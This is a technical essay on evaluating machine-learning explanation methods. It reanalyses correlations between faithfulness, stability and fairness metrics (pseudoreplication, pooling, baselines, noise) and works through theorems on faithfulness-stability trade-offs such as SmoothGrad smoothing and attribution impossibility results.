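If someone entered nine explainers' scores on one dataset three times, rho would stay the same but p would fall from 0.002 to 4 × 10⁻⁹, even though the repeats add no information. Three real datasets provide more information than three copies of one, but much less than 27 unrelated explainers would. Two rankings of nine explainers can be paired in 9! = 362,880 ways, and only two of these are perfect agreement and perfect reversal. So the exact two-sided p-value for a correlation among nine explainers can't be below 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 2,000 times the reported p-value.

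Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) avoids it in its main tests by averaging the results to one value per dataset before testing.

Small samples also need very strong correlations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These are the smallest values of rho, in either direction, that reach the conventional 5% level:

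| Number of explainers | Rho needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.38 |

The correlation of 0.87 is still statistically significant with a sample of nine explainers instead of 27 observations, but it is less precise. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 0.94 with 27 observations and from 0.49 to 0.97 with nine.

Small samples are a bigger problem for the weak correlations. With nine explainers, a rho of −0.15 between unfaithfulness and instability is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.57. Faithfulness and stability could therefore trade off fairly strongly or rise together fairly strongly. The graph study found no relationship between faithfulness and stability, but it was too small to show that there is none.

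### Inside each dataset

Someone choosing an explainer for one model and one dataset wants to know whether the explainers that are more faithful in that setting are also more stable. A correlation pooled across datasets does not measure this, because it also compares an explainer on one dataset with another explainer on a different dataset.

Agarwal and colleagues report each explainer's scores on each dataset, which is enough to recompute the correlations one dataset at a time. The values in brackets exclude the two random baselines.

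| Dataset | Unfaithfulness and group mismatch | Instability and counterfactual mismatch | Unfaithfulness and instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.97 (0.93) | 0.77 (0.57) | −0.15 (−0.57) |
| Recidivism | 0.95 (0.89) | 0.80 (0.58) | −0.18 (−0.52) |
| Credit defaulter | 0.95 (0.89) | 0.95 (0.89) | −0.12 (−0.18) |
| All 27 rows pooled | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.16 |

Unfaithfulness and group mismatch are even more strongly correlated within datasets than across them. Pooling the datasets weakened the correlation because the same unfaithfulness goes with different amounts of mismatch on different data. PGExplainer on German credit has an unfaithfulness of 0.074 and a group mismatch of 0.079. The plain gradient on the credit defaulter graph has a higher unfaithfulness, 0.092, but a lower mismatch, 0.042. This pair weakens the pooled correlation, even though nobody would need to choose between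 explainers run on different datasets.

The correlation between instability and counterfactual mismatch is less robust. Without the random baselines, it falls to 0.57 and 0.58 on two of the three datasets, well below the 0.79 required with seven explainers. The baselines score badly on both metrics, which substantially raised the pooled correlation of 0.86.

Unfaithfulness and instability can also be compared on the datasets without a sensitive attribute, since neither metric needs one. On three networks of scientific papers linked by citations, Cora, PubMed and Ogbn-arxiv, the same nine explainers give a rho of 0.51, 0.05 and −0.43, respectively. The change of sign is weak evidence of a real difference between the graphs, because none of these values reaches 0.70 in either direction. On Cora, much of the ranking also depends on tiny differences, since six of the nine explainers have an unfaithfulness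 between 0.001 and 0.004, in scores rounded to three decimals. It is unclear from these data whether the relationship varies from graph to graph or is absent everywhere.

### When pooling hides a relationship

Pooling can be far more misleading than it was in the graph study. Selbæk and Hammer propose a fidelity score that adds up the feature effects given by an explanation and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on data not used to produce the explanation. They correlated the score with five existing metrics to check whether it duplicates them.

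They compared SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects. The last two explainers draw a curve of how the model's output responds to each feature. They ran all four on every combination of 13 real datasets, four types of model and 20 random splits into training and test data, for a total of 13 × 4 × 20 = 1,040 combinations, or *cells*. They computed each correlation twice, once over all the rows together and once over the four explainers within each cell, averaged across cells.

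| Metric | What it measures | Pooled rho | Average rho within a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Error in forecasting changes in the output | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether the attributions of removed features track the change in output | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Max-sensitivity | Largest change in the explanation under small noise | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Complexity | How widely the attribution is spread over features | −0.09 | 0.00 |
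| Sparseness | How concentrated the attribution is | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Within a cell, where someone chooses between explainers, the new score is related to infidelity nearly as closely as it is to faithfulness correlation, but the pooled column shows little relation between the new score and infidelity. One likely reason is that infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output. The outputs are probabilities for some datasets and quantities such as wind speed for others, so a pooled ranking on infidelity partly sorts the datasets by their units.

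Max-sensitivity, a measure of instability, shows the opposite error. Its pooled correlation of −0.24 (p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵⁴) would suggest that more faithful explainers are more stable. Within cells the correlation is 0.04, with an interval that includes zero. The tiny p-value comes from treating all 4,160 rows as independent, and although it is strong evidence that the pooled correlation isn't zero, that correlation is the wrong quantity to use here.

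Lower infidelity is better and higher fidelity is better, so a positive correlation between the raw scores would mean that the two metrics disagree. Selbæk and Hammer interpret the 0.43 correlation as agreement, which makes sense only if they reversed infidelity first. Their table doesn't mention a reversal, and complexity and sparseness, which measure nearly opposite things, have opposite signs in the pooled column, as they would if the scores were raw. The contrast between 0.12 and 0.43 holds whether or not they reversed the scores.

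The intervals are also narrower than they should be. For infidelity, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.46 and treats the 1,040 cells as separate observations, though they come from only 13 datasets. (A single cell says almost nothing. With four explainers, rho can take just 11 values, and even perfect agreement has a p-value of 0.08.)

Social scientists have known about this problem since 1950, when the sociologist W. S. Robinson published a paper on ecological correlations, which are correlations between group averages. In the 1930 US census, states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals the correlation was +0.12, so inferring the individual relationship from the state averages would have given the wrong direction. Foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate, but they had settled in states where literacy was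 high.

A pooled correlation mixes differences between datasets with differences between explainers. Anything that shifts two metrics together from one dataset to the next will make them correlate in the pooled table, even if they are unrelated within every dataset. One such influence is the number of features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that its explanation metrics tended to rise with a dataset's number of features, most strongly for complexity, at 0.71.

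Pooling results across settings is still common. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, computes its main correlations between metrics over all datasets, models and explainer settings together, though it also gives results for each task in an appendix.

### Which explainers are in the comparison

Researchers include explainers that are well known or have working code, and then perhaps add a baseline. They don't draw them at random from all possible explainers, and each decision about which to include can change rho.

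In the graph study, the random baselines raised the correlation between unfaithfulness and instability. On German credit, it is −0.57 among the seven real explainers and −0.15 with the baselines included. Random node features score worst on both metrics there, and an item that is last on both makes the two orderings look more alike. Baselines are very useful as reference points. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) used three dummy explainers alongside nine real ones to check whether 14 metrics ranked them sensibly. But a user choosing between real explainers doesn't care how the metrics rank the dummies, and a correlation that depends on the dummies reflects whether the metrics can detect bad explainers.

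Real explainers can have just as much influence. GraphMASK is the best of the seven on both faithfulness and stability on the credit defaulter graph. With GraphMASK, the correlation is −0.18. Without it, the correlation is −0.89, which is just strong enough to reach the 5% level with six explainers. One decision about what to include would have turned "no relationship" into "a significant conflict". (Nobody should publish the −0.89, of course, because it comes from choosing which explainer to drop after looking at the results.)

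Near-duplicate explainers cause a less obvious problem. Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of edges or features in each explanation. Two unrelated random masks of that size disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the entries, so an explainer that picked unrelated edges each time would have an instability of about 0.375. On the Recidivism graph, random edges score 0.376, GNNExplainer scores 0.374 and PGExplainer scores 0.371. Their unfaithfulness is also similar, at 0.040, 0.042 and 0.056. The three are almost the same point on the chart, but they count as three of the nine points used to compute rho. The negative correlations without baselines come largely from the difference between this cluster of faithful but unstable edge explainers and the more stable, less faithful feature explainers.

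Research on sparse autoencoders provides a clearer test. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept people can understand, and they compare autoencoders on benchmark metrics much as they compare explainers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the metrics on artificial data with known features, where an autoencoder's true quality can be computed.

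On three variants of that data, Chanin scored nine autoencoders. Five were trained normally. Three were deliberately broken, two with random weights and one with a shuffled dictionary, and the ninth was a perfect one built from the true features. He reports the correlation between metric and true quality both for all nine and for the trained five alone:

| Metric | Variant of the data | All nine | Trained five |
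|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing: can a simple classifier recognise a concept from a few directions? | Features appear half as often | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Spurious correlation removal: can deleting a few directions remove a bias from a classifier? | Features appear 1.5 times as often | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, on features the autoencoder had no room to learn | Feature strengths vary more | −0.03 | 0.90 |

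In the first row, the metric separates working autoencoders from broken ones but can't rank the working ones. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to true quality rising and then falling across that panel, not to a fault in the metric. In the last row, the extra autoencoders hide a correlation that looks nearly perfect among the trained ones. That correlation should have been close to zero, since the metric was testing features that the autoencoders weren't expected to contain. With only five items, even a correlation of 0.90 isn't significant at the 5% level. On the main version of the data, with 35 trained autoencoders, adding the same four extremes changes the correlation for spurious correlation removal only from 0.65 to 0.64.

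The correlation also depends on how different the compared items are. Chanin found that the rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 for four autoencoders with very different designs, but 0.08 for four variants of one design. Developers mostly compare variants of one design, so the metrics agree least on the comparisons developers care about.

### Noise pulls correlations towards zero

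Part of that fall from 0.44 to 0.08 may be noise. Chanin ran each metric five times on a single autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Targeted probe perturbation, with 50 directions deleted, averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002.

The damage depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between the items. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in a metric's scores that comes from real differences. If the noise in two metrics is independent, then

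$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation, and rank correlations shrink in much the same way. Suppose the true scores of several autoencoders on targeted probe perturbation have a standard deviation of 0.021, the same as the noise. Half of the variance in the measured scores is then noise, so the reliability is 0.5. A true correlation of 0.8 with a noiseless metric would show up as 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57. If the other metric were equally noisy, it would show up as 0.4.

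When items are similar, the real differences between them are smaller but the noise doesn't shrink, so reliability falls. Chanin trained each of the four variants from three random starting points, and on several metrics each starting point produced a different winner. Two metrics whose winners are nearly random will appear to disagree even if they measure the same thing.

A correlation near zero could mean that the two measures are unrelated or that noise has hidden a relationship. On the credit defaulter graph, unfaithfulness ranges from 0.012 to 0.283 across explainers and instability from 0.036 to 0.426, with standard errors of at most 0.004, so noise can't have hidden a strong correlation. German credit is less clear, because its three least faithful explainers are within about two standard errors of one another. For both graphs, the standard errors measure variation between nodes and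 don't include variation from retraining the model.

Noise can also raise a correlation. If two metrics use the same altered copies of the input, an unlucky set of copies will make an explainer look worse on both. The formula above doesn't apply in that case, because the errors aren't independent.

### Shared property or shared technique?

The scores for unfaithfulness and group mismatch both come from running the model on masked input, and those for instability and counterfactual mismatch both come from comparing two explanations. The scores in each pair may therefore correlate partly because they share a method. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed the same problem in 1959. Two questionnaires about different personality traits may correlate because the traits go together, or because some people tick "agree" on every questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring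 every trait with every technique and comparing the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists the criteria for reading the table, which it applies to assessments of physical strain at work. A measure should correlate most strongly with a repeat of itself. Measures of the same trait by different techniques should correlate well, and more strongly than measures of different traits, even those made with the same technique.

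The graph study fills only part of such a table. It measures fairness preservation with both techniques, and those two scores correlate at 0.04. Its two strong correlations, 0.87 and 0.86, are each between different properties measured with the same technique. Campbell and Fiske's criteria require scores for the same property to correlate more strongly across techniques than scores for different properties do within one technique.

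Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that a low correlation between two measures of one concept can mean that a measure is invalid, or that people have given two legitimate concepts the same name. The second reading is more charitable, and preserving a model's gap between groups may simply be a different property from responding correctly to one person's flipped attribute.

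Desai and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the scores of 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Similarly, metrics of explanations can correlate because they share a formula, even if they measure different properties.

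To complete the table for explainers, researchers would need to measure both faithfulness and group fairness preservation without masking. On a model with known coefficients, for instance, they could measure faithfulness by comparing the attributions with the coefficients, and fairness preservation by comparing the weight of group membership in each explanation with its weight in the model. If faithfulness measured by masking still correlated with fairness preservation measured from the coefficients, a shared reliance on masking could not explain the correlation.

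### A correlation is not a trade-off

Suppose all of these problems are solved, and a large, clean study finds a rho of exactly 1 between unfaithfulness and instability. There can still be a trade-off between faithfulness and stability. Here are three invented explainers, with lower values better on both metrics:

| Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.25 |
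| C | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The more faithful explainer is always the more stable one, so anybody choosing among the three should take A. But A has a setting that controls how widely it averages over nearby inputs, and 0.05 and 0.10 are only its scores at the default:

| Setting of A | Unfaithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow averaging | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Default | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wide averaging | 0.09 | 0.06 |

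Wider averaging makes A more stable but less faithful, because it blurs details of the model's behaviour. A still beats B and C on both metrics at every setting, so rho stays at 1. If no other explainer can do better than A, its users face a real trade-off between stability and faithfulness that the correlation does not show.

The reverse is equally possible:

| Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Instability |
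|---|---|---|
| D, with 50 random samples | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Rho is now −1, but the apparent trade-off between faithfulness and stability arises because D was given too little computing time. D, like LIME, relies on random sampling, and 50 samples are so few that its explanation changes from run to run. With 5,000 samples, its unfaithfulness falls to 0.04 and its instability to 0.08, better than all three rows on both metrics.

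Finding a trade-off therefore takes a different experiment. Researchers have to vary the settings of good explainers, look for new explainers that improve both scores, and find out where improving one score starts to worsen the other. Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover explainers that nobody has built yet.

### What to report

A study of correlations across explainers should report the correlation within each dataset, and their average if a single number is needed. It can also report a pooled value, but only alongside the within-dataset correlations.

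The interval around that average should reflect uncertainty about both the explainers and the datasets. A bootstrap can do this by drawing new sets of explainers and datasets from the originals, with repeats allowed, recomputing the average correlation, and repeating the process thousands of times. Related explainers should be drawn as a group, so that five variants of one gradient method don't count as five independent results. Desai and colleagues draw families of AI models this way. A bootstrap would work poorly for the graph study, because its three datasets can be drawn in only ten different combinations. Listing the correlations with each explainer left out in turn would be more informative, and would have shown how much the result depended on GraphMASK.

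Papers should report correlations both with and without random baselines, along with the scores of individual explainers. The recalculations above were possible only because Agarwal and colleagues published such scores as well as their two headline correlations. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a template for documenting explanation metrics that covers some of this, including a metric's correlation with related metrics and an analysis of its stability.

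Finally, a study needs at least two metrics for each property that don't share a formula. Otherwise, a correlation between faithfulness and fairness could mean either that faithful explainers are fair or that the study measured the effect of masking twice.

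## Must a more stable explanation be less faithful?

Whether a more stable explanation must be less faithful depends on the model and on how noisy the explanation already is. Where a model's behaviour changes abruptly, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too. But many explanations vary more than the models they describe, and smoothing them can make them both more stable and more faithful.

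### A trade-off worked out in full

The single-input model f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 for every negative input and 1 for every positive one. Its gradient explanation therefore jumps at zero, so the inputs −0.001 and 0.001 get opposite explanations.

A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the input many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies. The noise usually follows a normal distribution, but the algebra is simpler with a plain window that runs from $x-h$ to $x+h$. The averaged gradient is then

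$$E_h(x) = \frac{x}{h} \quad \text{for } |x| \le h$$

and −1 or 1 elsewhere. The jump has become a ramp with slope 1/h, and that slope measures instability. For unfaithfulness, take the mean squared difference from the true slope over inputs between −1 and 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\big(f'(x)-E_h(x)\big)^2dx = \int_0^h\Big(1-\frac{x}{h}\Big)^2dx = \frac{h}{3}$$

| Half-width h | Steepest slope of the explanation | Mean squared error |
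|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.167 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the explanation five times more stable and five times less faithful.

On this model, with these two measures, no explainer can achieve a better trade-off than the window average. Suppose an explanation changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, with $L$ at least 1. Between $-x$ and $x$ it can change by at most $2Lx$, while the true slope changes by 2, so the errors at the two points add up to at least $2-2Lx$. The sum of their squares is smallest when the errors are equal, and each squared error is then $(1-Lx)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this minimum is 1/(3L), which the window average achieves with h = 1/L.

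The function |x| is also a very small neural network, the sum of two ReLUs, which are units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Image networks contain enormous numbers of ReLUs. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues note in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) that such networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their gradients noisy. Methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother pictures, but in effect they explain a smoother surrogate model. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting distortion the "explanation gap".

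For the function |x|, stability conflicts with faithfulness to the slope but not with faithfulness measured by completeness. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of 0 gives the attribution |x|, which is complete because it accounts for the whole difference from the reference output. This attribution also never changes faster than the input does.

### Jumps in the output

On some models, certain combinations of properties are impossible, however clever the explainer. Three such conflicts arise in different situations, and the third is not about faithfulness:

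| Where the conflict arises | What changes | What the explanation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The output jumps | The input, slightly | Account for the whole difference from the reference output |
| Two features are interchangeable | The model, through retraining | Rank features by how much each model uses them |
| A person could improve in opposite directions | The input, slightly | Point to a change that helps |

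One axiom in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* requires that when the input changes slightly, the explanation changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. No attribution that satisfies completeness can meet this requirement where the model's output jumps.

The attributions add up to the output minus the reference output, so if the output jumps by 0.4, the attributions must change by at least 0.4 in total, however close the two inputs are. If two applicants on either side of the jump differ by 0.001 in income, the explanation changes at least 400 times as much as the input, and if they differ by 0.0001, at least 4,000 times as much. No fixed multiple of the change in input can therefore limit the change in the explanation.

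A decision tree's output jumps at thresholds, and so does the output of forests and boosted ensembles built from trees. A ReLU network's score has kinks but no jumps, though a decision based on that score does jump. The bank in the toy loan model approves anyone who scores above 0.5, so an explanation of the *decision* faces this problem. The easiest way to avoid it is to explain the *score* instead. Otherwise the bank can explain a smoothed copy of its model and accept some unfaithfulness, or give two nearly identical applicants different explanations because the model treats them differently.

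### Interchangeable features

Suppose income and savings rise and fall together among the bank's customers, so that either one predicts repayment equally well. Retraining can then switch the model from using one to using the other without making it less accurate, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that change.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

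- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

The rankings order features by their importance across a whole dataset, not in one applicant's explanation. The only assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, is that for any two interchangeable features, one model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. If income and savings are interchangeable, a complete ranking has to place one above the other, say income above savings. A stable ranking keeps that order even for the model that relies more on savings, so it is unfaithful to that model.

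The assumption is mild. If two features are symmetric in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives another model with the same error and the opposite ranking of the two.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Still, completeness turns out to be unnecessary. Faithfulness to the income model already requires income on top, faithfulness to the savings model requires savings on top, and one fixed ranking can't do both. By the same definition, even a tie is unfaithful, because each model does rely on one feature more than the other. Ties are only a way out under a milder definition, on which a faithful ranking may leave a pair undecided but must never reverse the model's order. (A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions. It doesn't flag an assumption that the proof could do without.)

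To get justified ties, Caraker and colleagues train several models, average each feature's SHAP importance over them, and test whether the difference between two features is larger than chance. If it isn't, they report a tie. Where a real difference exists, they give the number of models needed to find it as

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. If the noise is roughly normal, this many models give the right order about 95% of the time. A difference half as large as the noise needs 11 models, and one a tenth as large needs 271. For truly interchangeable features no number is enough.

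Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. If the model that rejected an applicant relies on savings alone, a report that income and savings matter equally gives the wrong reason. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing explanations of one model from explanations of what a class of models tends to learn. The average is much more useful to a scientist studying which features predict repayment than to the applicant.

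They list three other ways to avoid the theorem: uncorrelated features, a training procedure that always gives the same model, and an algorithm with a built-in preference for certain features. A bank could get reproducible rankings by fixing its random seed, but whether income or savings ranked first would then depend on the seed.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their theory predicts that two retrained gradient-boosted tree models will disagree on the order of two interchangeable features half the time, and they measured disagreement 48% of the time on a breast cancer dataset.

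A flip in the ranking matters more when the two importances are far apart. For boosted trees, the idealised theory predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the model uses the favoured one 5.3 times as often as the other. The measured ratios ran from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. In a random forest, where the trees train independently, the theoretical ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Two forests may still rank the features differently, but the importance scores will show that the features are nearly equal.

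### Advice on what to change

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know what to do about it. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution *recourse sensitive* if it points in a direction where a change the person can manage would get them a good enough result. If several directions would work, the attribution can point in any of them. Stability here means continuity, so the attribution never jumps as the input changes. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for practically any measure of a good enough result, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

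The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose people want to raise their score by 0.5 and can change x by at most 1. Below −0.25 they can succeed only by moving left, so the attribution must be negative there. Above 0.25 they can succeed only by moving right, so it must be positive. From −0.25 to 0.25, moving either way works. A continuous attribution must pass through zero somewhere in that range, and at that point it doesn't indicate a direction, even though both would succeed.

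One of their examples is an automatic check that rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. When the two are equally bright, making the background darker or lighter would help, but the gradient is zero. LIME and SHAP also produced flat maps for such a picture, and following them would have changed the brightness of the whole image without adding contrast.

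Recourse sensitivity is different from faithfulness, though. The gradient of x² is 2x, which describes the slope exactly and changes smoothly, so it is faithful and stable. But at x = 0 the gradient is 0, so it is useless as advice about which way to move. An attribution can also be recourse sensitive but unfaithful, such as one that mentions only savings when an applicant could qualify by raising either income or savings and the model gives income more weight.

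The theorem also shows only that some models cause the conflict. A model avoids it if its accepted inputs form a convex region, so that anyone halfway between two accepted applicants is also accepted. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves smoothly as the applicant's data change. Linear models meet this condition, but even the toy loan model does not. Applicants with income, savings and debt of (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.89) both score exactly 0.5, while the applicant halfway between them scores 0.498. Advice for that model could still be stable, because convexity is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

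Fokkema and colleagues prefer to change the task. An explanation could list several directions that work, which removes the need to switch suddenly between them. Or it could use more abstract features in which the model is linear. In the profile picture example, "more contrast" is good advice however the person achieves it.

### Smoothing can improve both

The gradient of |x| predicts the effect of tiny changes in x perfectly and of larger changes badly. Infidelity, the squared error in predicting how the output responds to a change in the input, can be computed for tiny or larger changes.

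Take the input 0.05, where the gradient is 1, and let the evaluator move it by 0.2 in either direction. Moving down to −0.15 raises the output by 0.10, but the gradient forecasts a fall of 0.20. Moving up to 0.25 raises the output by 0.20, as forecast. The infidelity is (0.3² + 0²)/2 = 0.045. A window average does better:

| Half-width h | Attribution at 0.05 | Steepest slope | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
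| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | Infinite | 0.0450 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0250 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0234 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0241 |

Stability and faithfulness improve together until h reaches 0.2, and conflict beyond that. The conflict starts there because, for steps of size $a$ in either direction, the best possible attribution is the average slope between $x-a$ and $x+a$, which is the window average with h = a.

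Yeh and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. A smoothed explanation is at most as sensitive as the original explanations nearby are on average, and its infidelity satisfies

$$\text{infidelity after smoothing} \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average infidelity nearby}$$

$C_1$ compares the variation in the model's responses within the smoothing window with the size of the explanation's forecast errors. It is small when the explanation varies much more than the model does. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging. It can't exceed 1, and it is small when errors in opposite directions cancel out. With $C_1$ = 0.04 and $C_2$ = 0.3, the fraction is 0.3/0.6, so smoothing at least halves the infidelity.

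The paper gives the condition as $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but the bound's denominator is zero at $C_1 = 0.25$ and negative above it, so the theorem as printed only makes sense for $C_1$ below 0.25. The triangle inequality gives a slightly stronger bound, with denominator $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, that holds for any $C_1$ below 1.

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). These are some of the results on MNIST, with lower values better:

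| Explanation | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.23 | 1.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 2.75 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Optimised for low infidelity | 0.35 | 0.51 |

In all, they compared 12 explanations with their smoothed versions. Smoothing improved 22 of the 24 scores, and the other two stayed the same to two decimal places. As they widened the smoothing on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, as in the |x| example.

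The explanation in the last row of the table, which was computed to minimise infidelity directly, has a third of the infidelity of smoothed Integrated Gradients but is less stable. The contrast was sharper on ImageNet, where the optimised explanation had both the lowest infidelity (0.04) and the highest sensitivity (1.33). Smoothing made poor explanations more faithful and more stable, but in three of the four sets of results, choosing among the best explanations still meant giving up some of one for the other.

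An explanation that moves much more than its model must also be unfaithful somewhere. Yeh and colleagues put a lower limit on the worst infidelity within a small neighbourhood:

$$\text{worst-case infidelity} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\right)^2$$

$A$ is the most that the explanation's forecast moves within the neighbourhood. $B$ and $B'$ are the most that the model's output moves there and around the altered input. (The limit applies when $A$ is larger than $B$ and $B'$ together.)

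If the model is |x| and the input starts at −0.01, a shift of up to 0.02 can move it across zero. The gradient's forecast for a 0.5 fall in the input then changes from a rise of 0.5 to a fall of 0.5. The model responds almost identically on both sides of zero, so one of the forecasts must be badly wrong. $A$ is 1, and $B$ and $B'$ are 0.02 each, so the worst-case infidelity is at least 0.23. Its actual value is close to 1.

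### Why SmoothGrad appears to lose faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, prove this for SmoothGrad, and support it with tests of six explanation methods on four network architectures. Subhash and colleagues cite them in calling the trade-off "inevitable", but Tan and Tian say only that it "may" occur.

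The two results use different definitions of faithfulness. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) point out that with normally distributed noise and ordinary distances, Tan and Tian's faithfulness measure amounts to closeness to the plain gradient. The plain gradient therefore scores perfectly by definition, and smoothing can only worsen the score. Yeh and colleagues measured how well explanations predict the effects of larger changes to the input, which the plain gradient often gets wrong.

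*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) also measures fidelity by closeness to the plain gradient, and reports that stronger smoothing lowers it. Its proofs and image experiments concern a different kind of stability, namely how little a gradient map changes with the randomness of training. Smoothing improves this stability too.

Tan and Tian prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gets robust explanations without any smoothing, which is what "for free" in their title means. For gradients, faithfulness can improve as well, because lower curvature tightens the limits on both how much the gradient changes and how wrong its predictions are. If the model's curvature is at most $K$, moving the input by $r$ changes the gradient by at most $Kr$, and using the gradient to predict the output after a change of size $s$ gives an error of at most $Ks^2/2$.

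Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained to resist inputs designed to fool it. The gradient's sensitivity fell from 2.32 on the ordinary network to 0.21 on the robust one, and its infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. Some of the drop in infidelity may only reflect a flatter output, since infidelity is measured in the square of the output's units. Robust training is also only an option for someone who can replace the model, which an auditor explaining a bank's existing model can't do.

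### Choosing the balance directly

Tadesse and colleagues leave the balance to the user. Their method, POE, searches for the explanations $w_n$ of a set of inputs $x_n$ that minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\lVert w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_R\sum_{n,n'}S_{nn'}\lVert w_n-w_{n'}\rVert^2$$

The first sum is the distance from the gradients, and the second is the difference between the explanations of each pair of inputs, weighted by the inputs' similarity $S_{nn'}$. Further terms can cover other properties, such as simplicity. The terms' weights add up to 1, and each choice of weights gives one point on a curve of best available compromises.

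The smallest interesting case has two inputs on either side of zero in |x|, with gradients −1 and 1 and a similarity of 1. The best explanations are then $-t$ and $t$, where $t=\lambda_F/(4-3\lambda_F)$:

| Weight on faithfulness | Explanations | Unfaithfulness loss | Instability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 and 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
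| Close to 0 | About 0 and 0 | About 2 | About 0 |

The curve bends sharply. Accepting the first 0.5 of unfaithfulness removes three quarters of the instability, while removing the last 0.32 of instability adds another 0.72 of unfaithfulness. A user who can see the whole curve can stop where further stability would require a large loss of faithfulness.

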